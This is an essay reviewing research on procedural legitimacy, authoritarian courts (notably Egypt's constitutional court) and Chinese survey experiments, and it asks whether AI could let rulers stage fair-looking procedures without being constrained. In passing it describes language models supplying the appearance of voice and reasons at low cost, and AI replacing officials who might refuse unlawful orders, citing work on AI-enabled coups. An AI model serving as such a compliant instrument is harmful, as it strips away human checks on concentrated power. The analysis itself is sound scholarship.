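# AI systems as tools for making concentrated power look procedurally legitimate

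## What does it mean for power to look procedurally legitimate?

Power looks procedurally legitimate when the way officials reach a decision persuades people that those officials had the right to make it. The same fine can look more or less legitimate depending on how it is imposed. In one town, an inspector stops at a market stall, tells the trader to pay 500 dollars for blocking the pavement, and leaves. In another, the inspector files a complaint. The trader gets a notice that names the rule, comes to a hearing, and explains that a delivery van had pushed the stall forward. A week later, the tribunal imposes the same 500-dollar fine, with two pages of reasons why it did not believe the explanation.

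Most people would find the fine in the other town easier to accept, and they have some good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes an account in which a government should impose no penalty or serious loss on anyone without a hearing before an impartial and independent tribunal, a right to a lawyer, a chance to question witnesses, and reasons that respond to the evidence. These steps can change the result, since the van driver may turn up and confirm the story. They also treat the trader as someone with a view of the matter, which is why some philosophers connect legal procedure with dignity.

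Sometimes, though, the procedural steps change only how the loss feels. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of research on fair procedure, describes an American settlement conference at which the lawyers had already agreed on terms. The plaintiff wanted her day in court, and her lawyer feared she would refuse the terms because of it. The judge put on a robe, called her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and let her tell her story. She then accepted the settlement.

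A government can also stage a hearing, and this matters more when power is concentrated, meaning that a person or small group controls the state and no other body can effectively check or remove them. Rulers in that position have long kept courts, partly because a court makes the executive look constrained. AI might let them keep up that appearance more easily and with less risk of losing a case that matters to them.

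### Believing in an authority and being right to

The German sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people under it have faith in its authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists his three sources of this faith: long tradition, trust in a particular leader, and trust in the legality of the system. Weber thought this faith was worth studying because it produces steadier obedience than self-interest or habit does. Social scientists now call this perceived legitimacy, meaning people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and that they ought to obey it, whether or not they have good grounds for the belief.

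Justified legitimacy depends on the grounds for holding power, and philosophers disagree about what those grounds are. John Locke looked to the consent of the governed. John Rawls asked when a state may rightly use coercion. Joseph Raz asked whether people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the authority than by judging for themselves. No survey could settle which of them is right, and a ruler could have overwhelming public faith and still fail all of their standards.

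Still, the two senses are connected. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that people don't just believe or disbelieve in an institution. They also have ideas about what would justify it, and can hold it to those standards. The plaintiff in the empty courtroom presumably thought a hearing mattered because a judge who listens might decide differently. If she had learned that her testimony had no effect on the terms, her own standard would have counted against the settlement. Faith based on procedure is therefore vulnerable to information about how the procedure really works, probably more so than faith based on tradition.

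### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, rather than of the decision itself. Research on how people judge it began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the presentation of evidence and argument. They found that American students tended to consider a procedure fairest when a third party made the decision but each side's advocate presented its case.

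Tom Tyler is the psychologist most closely associated with research on procedural justice. His *What Is Procedural Justice?* drew on interviews with 652 citizens who had recently dealt with the police or courts. The perceived fairness of the process had a major influence on both their satisfaction with the outcome and their view of the authorities. Four components recur in this work, and Tyler's later review, *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, sorts them into two pairs. Voice and neutrality concern how the decision is made. People want to tell their side before anyone decides, and they want someone who applies the rules consistently and without bias. Respect and trustworthy motives concern how the person is treated. People want courtesy, regard for their rights, and signs that the official is sincerely trying to do right by them.

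Some components of procedural legitimacy matter more than others. In *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, people's views of the courts depended most on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about the public, ahead of voice and neutrality. This is evidence against the idea that a court can win trust merely by being consistent, which is what software is usually good at.

People act on these judgments as well as reporting them. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced quick, non-binding arbitration hearings for car accident claims worth up to $15,000, hoping to relieve its courts. According to MacCoun, the hearings mostly drew in people who would otherwise have settled privately, and settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases. The most common reason litigants gave was wanting to tell their side of the story. In a study of arbitration in federal courts across nine states, litigants'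 acceptance of the arbitrator's award was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the process had been (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

People who know a result is wrong can see it as unfair even when the procedure was good. When researchers gave people independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, those people judged a conviction unfair however good the trial had been.

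Almost all of this research measures what people think of a procedure, so it is evidence about perceived legitimacy and cannot show that the procedure deserved their good opinion. MacCoun warns that authorities may use the appearance of respect and voice as "an inexpensive way to coopt citizens" and draw attention away from unfair outcomes.

### Rule of law, rule by law and pure legality

Even an entirely fair hearing for the trader does not show whether anyone could hold the ruler to the law. *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?* (Fu, Xu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes three terms for the possibilities.

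Under the rule of law, the law also binds the people with the most power. Suppose a president orders a trader's stall cleared to make room for a relative's hotel. A court finds that no statute allows the order, so the stall stays.

Rule by law means using law to govern others, and applying it accurately and consistently only as far as that serves control. For example, inspectors fine the traders who signed a petition against the mayor. Each fine is correct under the pavement rule, but the inspectors ignore the same offence at every other stall.

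Pure legality means enforcing whatever the law says, accurately and consistently. It implies nothing about rights or limits on the ruler. For example, well-trained inspectors might fine everyone who blocks the pavement, including the police chief's brother. Their colleagues might just as consistently enforce a law against criticising the president, while no law restricts the president's own powers. As Fu and colleagues point out, such a country has legality without the rule of law. Their survey experiment in China suggests that this kind of legality wins some acceptance by itself.

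The three can look identical to the trader, because any of them could produce the same correct fine. Telling them apart requires looking at many cases, including cases against powerful people.

Waldron (2019) argues in *Rule by Law* that rule by law is more than a counterfeit, because a regime that really practises it accepts a discipline and deserves some credit for doing so. On this view, a government can hardly rule through law unless its orders are fairly general, clear, public and stable, and laid down in advance. People then know which rules officials will apply to them. The legal philosopher John Finnis went further and held that a tyranny has no reason of its own to accept such constraints. In the best-known reply, Raz argued that observing legal form makes law effective as sharpness makes a knife effective, equally well for good and bad purposes.

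Both sides are partly right. A published rule restrains the inspector, and it restrains the ruler a little, because the ruler has to amend it before changing course. How much it restrains the ruler depends on how hard it is to amend and on whether the ruler can simply take a case away from the court. It therefore seems better to treat bindingness as a matter of degree, as David Dyzenhaus's "continuum of legality" does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A country's place on the continuum depends on how far people can turn to the law for protection when power is used against them.

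### Courts, offices and three kinds of software

States apply law to people mainly through adjudication and administration. Adjudication decides disputes between two citizens, or between a citizen and the state, on the basis of evidence and argument. In administration, offices make decisions about benefits, permits, taxes and detention, often from the file alone, with a hearing only if the person objects. Legal theorists have worried most about discretion in administration. The English jurist A. V. Dicey regarded official discretion as a threat to the rule of law. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, answered that modern government cannot do without discretion, and that it lets officials fit a decision to the individual.

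Software shifts discretion from the clerk at the counter to whoever designs or configures the system. How it does so depends on the kind of software, and the term "AI" covers at least three kinds.

The simplest automated systems apply fixed rules, such as demanding repayment when recorded income exceeds a set figure. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked this way. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts, it calculated welfare recipients' debts by automatically averaging their incomes, a method it applied consistently but that a Royal Commission found unlawful.

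Statistical scores come from patterns in past cases. COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used in sentencing, turns a 137-point questionnaire into an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A 2024 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, objects that defendants cannot see how the company's formula produced their score.

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can summarise files, answer questions and write legal reasons. A rule engine or a score can offer consistency, which is one part of neutrality, but it can't hear the trader out. An LLM can invite the trader's account, reply courteously, mention the delivery van and write the two pages of reasons. It can supply the outward signs of all four of Tyler's components, at very little cost per case, whether or not the trader's account affected the fine. *Gradual Disempowerment*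 (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions step by step, considers AI that drafts legislation, interprets it and perhaps judges cases. It warns that human discretion could shrink and that law could become so complex that people struggle to deal with it directly.

Governments commonly answer such worries by keeping an official in charge of the final decision. The Just Security article questions whether this is enough, citing automation bias. People who work alongside an automated system come to defer to it, and those who see its answer first tend to stay close to it.

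### The possibility of refusal

A ruler who works through people always runs the risk that they won't cooperate. Judges can acquit, and clerks can lose a file, ask for the order in writing, or resign and talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, treats this risk as a basic limit on power, because even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Forethought's more recent post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

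The possibility that judges and officials might refuse to carry out an order can restrain a ruler even if none of them does, because a ruler who expects resistance may never give it. It also gives the procedure some of its credibility, since a verdict means more when the judge could have reached the opposite one. Still, many judges and officials have done what rulers wanted, and some who drag their feet are obstructing a lawful policy or waiting for a bribe.

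People who run a procedure can refuse the ruler. The central question is whether replacing them with software removes that possibility while the procedure still looks fair.

That question rests on two assumptions, and either could be false. People may not accept a machine's hearing as fair, in which case power would lose even the appearance of legitimacy. Refusal may also survive in another form, because developers could build systems that put the law ahead of any leader's instructions. Forethought expects public pressure for such systems but worries that a determined leader might override it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says that AI agents might make law more consistent and so arguably strengthen the rule of law, but warns that AI enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the agents. Much depends on who can change the software and whether anyone else would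 notice.

### Three tests for a procedure

Whether a procedure is fair between ordinary parties shows in routine cases whose outcome the ruler does not care about, such as a tenant's dispute with a landlord or a dispute over a trader's use of the pavement. An investigator can compare how similar people fare in these cases and check whether the written reasons match the file.

One test is whether people believe the procedure is fair. Surveys and experiments can help show this, as can people's behavior, such as whether those who lose comply or appeal. The staged hearing in the empty courtroom would pass this test.

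Evidence that a procedure binds the ruler has to come from political cases, where the ruler cares about the outcome. The strongest evidence is whether the ruler has obeyed adverse decisions and who can dismiss the judge, rewrite the rule or retrain the model. If few rulings go against the government, it may be behaving lawfully, avoiding court when its case is weak, or facing judges who are afraid.

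A procedure can pass any of these tests and fail the others. A system that merely follows the law can treat tenants and landlords fairly without constraining the ruler. A benefits program could make accurate decisions and still be widely hated. A court that strikes down a popular leader's decree constrains the leader but may lose the public's trust. The most common mistake is probably to infer how a system handles political cases from how it handles routine ones, because routine cases are far more numerous. Software might decide a million tenancy disputes scrupulously, but that record would be very little evidence of how the dozen cases a year that the ruler cares about are decided, because the people who control the system could send those cases to a judge of their choosing.

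## Why do authoritarian rulers keep courts, and what do courts cost them?

Many authoritarian governments keep ordinary courts, and some have given them real independence. Moustafa and Ginsburg's *The Functions of Courts in Authoritarian Politics* (2008) describes five uses these rulers have for courts: controlling opponents, claiming legal legitimacy, disciplining officials, reassuring investors, and distancing themselves from unpopular policies. Courts need no independence to control opponents, as Stalin's show trials demonstrated, but the other four uses work only if somebody believes that the judges sometimes decide for themselves.

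### What courts do for a ruler

Brazil's military government, which ruled from 1964 to 1985, had good relations with its judges and prosecuted many of its opponents in court. Argentina's generals distrusted their judges and kept political cases out of court. Their violence outside the law was far more arbitrary and more often lethal than repression in Brazil. For an opponent of the government, a trial before a deferential Brazilian judge was usually much safer than being seized by the Argentine army.

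Ferdinand Marcos kept the Philippine Supreme Court open for the sake of appearances. When he declared martial law in 1972, he arrested opponents, banned political parties and took over the media, but he promised that the court would enforce "checks and balances" under what he called constitutional authoritarianism. The court then accepted both martial law and his new constitution. Two of its justices wrote that only a stronger force could challenge a government that had won power by force.

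Rulers can also use courts to learn what officials are doing. A president in the capital rarely hears that a district officer is taking bribes, especially after closing the newspapers that might have reported it. If citizens can sue the officer, they do the monitoring. China set up about 1,400 administrative courts from 1988 onwards, partly for this purpose. *Law and Courts in Authoritarian Regimes* (Moustafa 2014) cites a finding that plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in 40% of cases. Mexico's ruling party, in power for seven decades, encouraged people to sue over how an individual bureaucrat had applied a policy, rather than over the policy itself.

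A government strong enough to protect a factory can also seize it, so investors have little reason to trust its promise not to unless someone can enforce that promise. Egypt created a constitutional court in 1979 largely to solve this problem. The court later struck down rent controls that the government wanted to end but was afraid to repeal, which is an example of the fifth use on the list.

### The price of being believed

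The historian E. P. Thompson argued that law cannot work as ideology unless it shows some independence from gross manipulation. Otherwise, he wrote, it will "mask nothing, legitimize nothing." A court can therefore persuade people only if it sometimes rules against the ruler, which lets opponents use it to challenge the ruler.

A simple formula gives a sense of the price. Let p be the share of government acts that the audience thinks lawful. Suppose the court upholds every lawful act, and let q be the chance that it upholds an unlawful one. After a ruling for the government, someone who reasons correctly should believe that the act was lawful with probability

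p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The numerator counts the lawful acts, and the denominator adds the unlawful ones that the court upholds. Suppose people think half of 100 acts are lawful. If the court upholds every unlawful act (q = 1), the ruler loses no cases, but a favorable ruling gives people no information, and their belief that an upheld act is lawful stays at 0.5. If the court upholds only a fifth of the unlawful acts (q = 0.2), it approves the 50 lawful acts and 10 unlawful ones. Belief after a favorable ruling then rises to 50/60, or 0.83, but the ruler loses 40 of the 100 cases.

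| Share thought lawful (p) | Chance of upholding an unlawful act (q) | Belief after a ruling for the government | Acts struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 72% |

The last two rows show that the same court does little harm to a government with a good reputation but is ruinous for one with a bad reputation, which would lose most of its cases and still not convince people about the cases it won.

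The court also can't raise people's average opinion of a fixed set of acts. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, 60 of 100 acts survive. People are 83% confident that each of those was lawful and certain that the other 40 were unlawful, so their average confidence is still 50%. The ruler gains only if the added confidence in the surviving acts outweighs the harm from the defeats. It could, for example, if investors won't build until they are 80% sure that the rules will hold.

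This analysis assumes that judges can tell lawful acts from unlawful ones, that typical acts come to court, that the ruler obeys, and that people know both p and q. In practice, people have to estimate q, mostly by watching whether the government ever loses. The formula's least realistic assumption is probably that the government's behavior is fixed. A government that expects to lose may break the law less often, which would raise p and reduce what the ruler gives up by keeping a court. It may also keep its worst acts out of court.

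The formula also leaves out that the 40 defeats show opponents they can win. A ruler may regret this even if every one of the defeats is tolerable.

### Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court

Gamal Abdel Nasser, who led Egypt after the coup of 1952, had shown investors what an unchecked government could do. Between 1960 and 1964 his government nationalised nearly the whole private sector, and in 1969 he dismissed more than 200 judges and other judicial officials in what Egyptians call the massacre of the judiciary. Egyptians sent about $2 billion a year abroad, roughly three and a half times what they invested at home, according to *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (Moustafa, 2007).

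Anwar Sadat, who succeeded Nasser in 1970, began by promising to protect property. A 1971 law restricted seizures, and a new constitution also protected property, except "in the cases specified in the law." The government reported that 99.98% of voters had approved the constitution, a figure that is unlikely to have convinced anyone that procedure would restrain the government. A more generous investment law followed in 1974, but genuine foreign investment came to only about $442 million over the decade. Just 19% of the money in projects under the new rules went into industry, where owners wait longest for a return and have the most to lose from a seizure.

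*Law versus the State* (Moustafa 2003) traces how these failures led to the court. Between 1971 and 1978 the government circulated eight draft laws for a constitutional court. All of them kept it under executive control, most by giving judges short renewable terms. In 1979, with foreign debt at $15.4 billion, Sadat accepted an independent court. Mahmoud Fahmy, who had worked on the first draft of the court's law, told Moustafa that Sadat intended it "to keep the foreign investor at ease." Mustafa Khalil, the prime minister at the time, explained that the ruling party's majority could undo any guarantee parliament gave, so investors needed one from elsewhere.

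The new Supreme Constitutional Court could strike down legislation, and the government could not remove its justices. The court ran its own finances and disciplined its own members. Its justices could not accept the well-paid ministry consultancies that the government used to reward cooperative judges elsewhere. The president appointed the chief justice, but for two decades always chose the court's most senior member.

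The court gave investors what they wanted. It struck down limits on compensation for property that Nasser had seized, and thousands of people received payments. It then showed the same independence in political cases. It found the national election laws unconstitutional in 1987 and 1990, forcing parliament to dissolve both times. It made the government legalise an opposition party in 1988 and loosened the libel rules for newspapers during the 1990s. By 1995, ten of Egypt's thirteen opposition parties owed their legal status to court rulings, mostly by administrative courts.

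The Egyptian government put up with the court partly because it could make unpopular reforms, such as loosening rent control. Nasser had frozen rents and let tenants pass their leases on to relatives. Decades later, a good apartment in central Cairo could cost three dollars a month, and landlords had stopped building and repairing. When a minister proposed lifting the controls on older buildings in 1994, fierce protests in the newspapers led the government to shelve the bill. The court instead removed the controls piece by piece. In February 1997 it struck down the freeze on commercial rents, which affected at least 800,000 tenants. The government then passed a milder law that kept most tenants in place and raised their rents gradually. It got much of the reform it wanted while appearing to protect tenants from the judges.

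Meanwhile, activists had discovered that they could sue without a mass movement or much money. The Center for Human Rights Legal Aid, founded in 1994, brought 500 cases in its first full year and 1,616 in 1997. Only another court could refer a law to the constitutional court, so the center filed 50 separate cases against the law on trade union elections, hoping that some judges would refer it. Ten did, and within months the constitutional court struck down part of the law.

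By the late 1990s economic reform had slowed and the government needed the court less, while the court's rulings were costing it more. In 1998 President Hosni Mubarak, Sadat's successor, limited the compensation that taxpayers could claim after a ruling against a tax law, because pending cases on the sales tax alone might have cost the state $2.3 billion. The government also went after the court's allies by cutting human rights groups off from the foreign money that nearly all of them depended on. The justices responded in June 2000 by striking down the new law restricting such groups, and a month later they ruled that judges must supervise every polling station. People whom Moustafa considers credible told him that the court had also privately threatened to decide sensitive cases against the government if the court lost its independence.

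Voting inside the polling stations was clean in that autumn's election, but security forces kept opposition voters away, in places by blocking roads two or three kilometres from the polls. Opposition candidates still won more seats than at any time since 1990. Mubarak praised the court's ruling on television as a step forward for democracy.

Mubarak ended the court's independence without changing the law. When the chief justice retired in late 2001, Mubarak ignored the custom of promoting the senior justice and appointed Fathi Naguib, the second most powerful official in the Ministry of Justice. Naguib had drafted most of the repressive laws of the previous decade, including the one on associations that the court had just struck down. Naguib soon announced five additional justices, which enlarged the court by half. Brown (2013), in *Egypt*, describes how a series of such chief justices gradually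 tamed the court during the 2000s.

The court became powerful again after the revolution of 2011. The generals who took over let it choose its own chief justice, and in June 2012 it dissolved the first parliament elected after the revolution, within hours of hearing the arguments. A year later the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and made the chief justice acting president. The court was perhaps more influential than ever, but Brown describes how Morsi's supporters had come to see it as part of a hostile state, so its rulings were unlikely to reassure them.

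Judges in other courts resisted again under Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who removed Morsi and later became president. In 2016 his government agreed to hand two Red Sea islands, Tiran and Sanafir, to Saudi Arabia, and courts repeatedly annulled the agreement. According to Khalil's *This Country has Laws* (2024), parliament then approved the transfer, the constitutional court set the earlier rulings aside, and the judges who had ruled against the president soon lost their posts or promotions. In 2017 Sisi also took the power to appoint the heads of the highest judicial bodies, despite those bodies' protests, Egypt Today reported. Constitutional amendments in 2019 made this power permanent. The president may now pick each head from the seven most senior deputies, according to the International Commission of Jurists (2019). In a leaked memo quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Egypt constitutional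 amendments entrench repression* (2019), judges of Egypt's top administrative court system warned parliament that the changes would "demolish judicial independence."

### How rulers choose which cases to lose

Even at its boldest, Egypt's constitutional court left alone the powers the government relied on most. In 1984 it upheld the emergency security courts, which tried political cases with fewer safeguards and no appeal to the ordinary courts, and it then dismissed dozens of further challenges to them. Even the security courts sometimes ruled against the government. In 1990 one acquitted the preacher Omar Abdel Rahman and 48 followers after hearing that interrogators had tortured them into confessing. In 1992 Mubarak began sending such cases to military courts, where serving officers on two-year terms sat in secret. In less than two and a half years he sent them 483 civilians, and they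 sentenced 64 to death. A challenge to these trials reached the constitutional court in 1995, and eight years later the court had still not ruled on it.

Moustafa calls this "insulated liberalism." The government could tolerate independent judges because it could take the cases it could not risk losing elsewhere. Similarly, ordinary judges in Franco's Spain were fairly independent in their appointment and promotion, while special tribunals took the political cases. The government could then point to the ordinary judges as proof that it respected the law. Moustafa and Ginsburg suggest that rulers generally divert more cases from the ordinary courts when those courts are less compliant.

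Governments can also contain judges in ways less conspicuous than special courts. They can limit what people may sue over. China's law on suing officials covered personal and property rights but left out speech, assembly and association. They can reduce the number of judges who can review legislation, as Turkey's generals did in 1982 by concentrating that power in one court. They can also leave the judges alone and stop the people who bring them cases, as Egypt did.

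Career incentives may be the least visible way to control judges. Under Augusto Pinochet, Chile's courts were formally independent of the government, and the Supreme Court controlled the evaluation and promotion of every judge below it. Its senior judges believed that judges should stay out of politics, and they held back colleagues who defended rights too boldly, so Pinochet hardly needed to interfere. Formal measures of judicial independence can therefore mislead, because rulers have no reason to attack a court that always anticipates their wishes.

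The German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel, who practised labor law in Berlin under the Nazis until he fled in 1938, had already described a divided legal system in *The Dual State* (1941). He argued that Germany had two states at once. In the normative state, courts applied statutes and enforced contracts, as a capitalist economy needs them to. In the prerogative state, the party and the police acted without legal limits. A manufacturer could sue a supplier over a late delivery and expect the judge to apply the commercial code, provided the Gestapo took no interest in either of them. The boundary between the two states offered no protection, because the prerogative state decided which matters were political and could take over any case at any time.

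In the formula, a dual state has two values of q, perhaps 0.2 in routine cases and 1 in political ones. People who keep the two apart will trust the courts about contracts and ignore what they say about dissidents. But people who make the common mistake of judging political cases by routine ones will believe the ruler in both, even though the ruler never loses a political case. This works less well when the boundary is easy to see, as it is when political cases go to a military tribunal. In Russia, according to research summarised in Moustafa's 2014 review, the same courts handle both kinds of case, and officials tell the judge what to decide in a small number of sensitive ones. An outsider would struggle to identify those from the docket.

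### Who is the audience?

Scholars often assert that courts make authoritarian rulers look legitimate, but they measure this effect far less often. Marcos's speeches are good evidence that he thought a functioning court was worth advertising, but they can't show whether Filipinos believed him. Moustafa and Ginsburg write only that a legal veneer "may in fact" improve a ruler's image with some groups. The effect is also hard to check across countries. In a 2014 review, Moustafa warns against large statistical comparisons because no readily comparable data exist, so most of the evidence consists of case studies by people who know one country well. These studies explain well why a ruler created a court, but they are much weaker evidence of how the court affected public opinion.

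The general public may not have been the main audience. For Sadat it was investors, if Fahmy and Khalil remembered correctly when they spoke to Moustafa two decades later. Japan's rulers rebuilt their legal system in the late nineteenth century largely for Western governments, which had called Japanese law barbaric to justify unequal treaties. South Korea and Taiwan kept up constitutional appearances during the Cold War while depending on American protection. In Chile, the constitutional tribunal of 1981 settled disputes among the four branches of the armed forces.

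The audience matters because different audiences watch different cases. A foreign bank cares how judges treat loans but may not care about the trial of a journalist. A ruler who needs only the bank can therefore offer reliable commercial courts without giving up any political control. Singapore has come close to this, and in a review of the book that Moustafa and Ginsburg's essay introduces, Schor notes that its model is likely to appeal to governments that want growth without political freedom. Research on Sudan suggests that a government can even reassure investors without using domestic judges, by sending their disputes to international arbitration, which gives local activists no court to use.

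The investor explanation seems better supported for Egypt, because people who took part in the decision gave it and the timing fits. Sadat did talk constantly about the rule of law, partly to distance himself from Nasser's failures, and he may well have wanted Egyptians to believe him. Survey experiments can directly test the separate question of whether people in such a country think better of their government because it follows legal procedure.

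## Does legal procedure win acceptance when it does not limit the ruler?

In spring 2021, Fu and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,040 people in Chinese cities to test whether legality alone makes a government more acceptable. Each person read four short stories about a fictional Country W, in which the authorities cleared street vendors, restricted fireworks sales, removed television series from a streaming platform and censored posts on an online forum. The researchers randomly varied how the authorities carried out these actions. Nobody in the stories could challenge the actions in court, so the procedure never limited the government.

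In the television story, a Mr Zhang is looking forward to a South Korean series, finds that the platform has removed it, and asks why. The versions of the story differ only in procedure. In every version, the platform removes 20 series that year, a tenth of its catalogue, and 70% of its users are satisfied with it.

| Step | What it looked like in the television story | Average effect on perceived legitimacy, all four stories |
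|---|---|---|
| Issuing a rule | The regulator issued a legal document with 20 standards, instead of passing on the "spirit" of a meeting | None detectable |
| Publishing it | The regulator put the full document on government websites | None detectable |
| Training staff | Reviewers attended training and passed a national examination | About 0.15 standard deviations |
| Explaining on request | The platform wrote to Mr Zhang, naming the standard the series had broken | About 0.3 standard deviations |

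A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 62% of it, and a gain of 0.15 would move them above about 56%. Neither effect changed the size of the other. Each effect was also about the same for rich and poor respondents, and for supporters and critics of the Chinese government.

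The most surprising result is that publishing the rule had no effect. Training helped no more when the authorities also published the rule than when they didn't. The common theory that people like law because it tells them what officials will do predicts otherwise, since people can hardly plan around a rule they have never seen. Fu and colleagues conclude that respondents valued accurate enforcement at least partly for its own sake, perhaps because it seems neutral. They also suspect that people doubted they could understand the published rules. Either way, the result suggests that a government could keep its rules secret, enforce them carefully, and win about as much approval as if it had published them.

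Earlier work, including Pierre Landry's *The Institutional Diffusion of Courts in China* (2008), suggested another explanation, that law makes rulers look good by giving the impression that courts check them. That explanation is unlikely here because no judges appear in the stories.

The experiment is weaker evidence about consistency than it first appears. Respondents were told only that trained reviewers had attended training sessions and passed an examination, not that they made more consistent decisions, so respondents may have been rewarding effort or credentials. Training also made no difference in the television story. The researchers suggest this may be because people didn't believe that anyone could censor television in a truly legalistic way.

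The explanation effect has a similar complication, because the explanation was compared with no reply at all. Some of the 0.3 may have arisen because ignoring Mr Zhang lowered acceptance, rather than because giving him reasons raised it. The reply also did not bring the series back, so, like the hearing in the empty courtroom, it could change only how he felt about losing.

In the main experiment, the authorities explained a decision only when they had also issued a formal rule, so the researchers ran a follow-up with 420 new respondents to separate the effects of the two. Explanation again raised perceived legitimacy by about 0.3 standard deviations, whether or not there was a formal rule.

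Fu and colleagues also asked how much people trusted Country W's government as a whole. The 187 people who saw all four steps in every story trusted it 0.4 standard deviations more than the 175 who saw only secret rules, with no training or explanations. Another 520 people saw a random mixture from story to story, and they did not trust the government significantly more than the secret-rules group did. A government may therefore have to follow procedure fairly reliably before people trust it more overall. The comparison can't show which steps raised trust.

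### How far the result travels

Fu and colleagues say the training effect amounts to three or four percentage points of public support, enough to make a narrowly unpopular measure comfortably popular. This seems too confident, because they appear to have divided a gain of about 0.12 points by the three points between the bottom and top of their scale. The result measures how far the average answer moved, not how many people switched from disapproval to approval.

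A bigger problem is that the country was invented. The story told readers that the reviewers in Country W had passed an examination, and readers had no reason to doubt it. A real government has to persuade people that its inspectors are well trained, and people may judge that claim by their own experience with inspectors. The experiment therefore shows how people react to procedure when they believe the description of it.

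Respondents may also have hidden their opinions. The researchers expected censorship to be controversial, yet respondents rated the censorship of forum posts 1.97 out of 3 on average, where 2 means "quite reasonable," and the clearing of street vendors only 1.69. Perhaps they minded the censorship less, or perhaps they were more careful about criticising it. Caution that raised everyone's score equally would not create a difference between versions of a story, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. But caution could distort the results if people felt safer criticising untrained officials than trained ones.

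The sample covered 26 provinces and matched targets for age, gender and education, but it left out rural China and anyone who doesn't answer online surveys. The result may not hold in other countries either. American research has generally found that officials gain very little legitimacy from acting legally compared with treating people fairly. In *Does “Pure Legality” Produce Political Legitimacy?*, a set of slides about the experiment, the researchers lean towards thinking that the effect is specific to some countries, and that Chinese people may have historical reasons to care more about legality than Americans do.

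### Does it help to have a court say it?

In *Judicial Legitimation in China*, Chen and Li (2019) asked whether courts, and in particular the Supreme People's Court (SPC), could persuade people to support a policy. The SPC is China's highest court and also issues general rules that lower courts follow. Unlike Fu and colleagues, who described procedural steps without a court, Chen and Li tested the effect of naming a court without describing any procedure.

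Chen and Li surveyed 806 university students in person in two large cities. The students read an argument against making marital rape a crime and an argument for holding writers legally liable if they question the deeds of revolutionary heroes. The researchers kept the wording the same but randomly attributed each argument to the SPC, a local court, a national or local government agency, or a source with no power to regulate. The source with no such power was a prominent lawyer for the marital rape argument and Xinhua, the state news agency, for the argument about heroes. Some students also read a counterargument. They then rated their support for each policy from 1 to 9.

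Courts were no more persuasive than government agencies, and the SPC was no more persuasive than a local court. When the lawyer argued against criminalising marital rape, students' average support for criminalising it was 7.06. Support was 0.32 points lower when a court made the argument, a borderline result, and 0.52 points lower when the police authorities made it, which was clearly distinguishable from chance. On the question about heroes, neither courts nor agencies were detectably more persuasive than Xinhua.

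Fear of contradicting the authorities probably doesn't explain much of this. Average support for punishing the writers stayed between 5.0 and 5.7, close to the neutral point of 5, even though every student had just read an official or semi-official argument in favor.

Chinese courts may add little to the central government's credibility because the government already has more than they do. In the World Values Survey of 2012, which Chen and Li cite, 71% of Chinese respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the courts, but 85% had that much in the government in Beijing. In the United States in 2011, the figures were 54% for the courts and 33% for the government in Washington. These figures suggest that a Chinese leader would gain much less from a judge's endorsement than an American president would. They should be read with some caution, because people in China may feel less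 free to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government.

Chen and Li conclude that China's leaders may benefit from acting through law without needing courts to govern. Their evidence covers only part of that conclusion. They measured whether people came to agree with a policy, but a litigant who loses may comply with the ruling while still thinking the judge was wrong, and a ruler may care more about compliance than agreement. The courts in the experiment also heard no evidence and decided no dispute, so the students had no procedure to judge.

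### Hearing about the law

Susan Whiting studied a real legal service in *Authoritarian "Rule of Law" and Regime Legitimacy* (2016). In 2007 and 2008 her team worked with local agencies in a rural county in central China on a year-long campaign to publicise the government's legal aid center. The campaign used television features, newspaper advertisements, billboards and travelling performances. A similar county had no campaign. The team interviewed 484 people across the two counties before and after the campaign.

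The share of people who had heard of legal aid rose from 11.3% to 16.4% in the county with the campaign and from 10.9% to 11.2% in the other. Trust in the county government, which ran the legal aid center, rose in the campaign county relative to the other. Trust in village leaders, who provided no legal aid, did not clearly rise. Whiting argues that people trusted the government more because they had learned what it offered.

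That may be right, but if the team re-interviewed about 240 people in each county, an extra five percentage points is only about a dozen people. The advertisements may also have improved people's opinion of the government in ways that had little to do with legal aid. Only one county had the campaign, so anything else that happened there that year could look like an effect of it.

Most people in Whiting's sample had never had the kinds of dispute her team asked about. Like the respondents in the two experiments, they were judging law mostly without firsthand experience of it.

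### Using the law

People in China who have been to court tend to think less of the courts than people who have not. *Popular Attitudes towards Dispute Processing in Urban and Rural China* (Michelson, 2008) reports surveys of 1,124 households in Beijing in 2001 and 2,902 rural households in 2002. In both places, people who had never been to court gave more positive than negative assessments of the courts. Beijing residents with a disappointing experience gave negative assessments four times as often as other respondents.

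Even people who had a positive experience with the courts viewed them slightly more negatively than people with no experience. The same was true in the countryside. Contact with the police lowered confidence whether or not the person came away satisfied.

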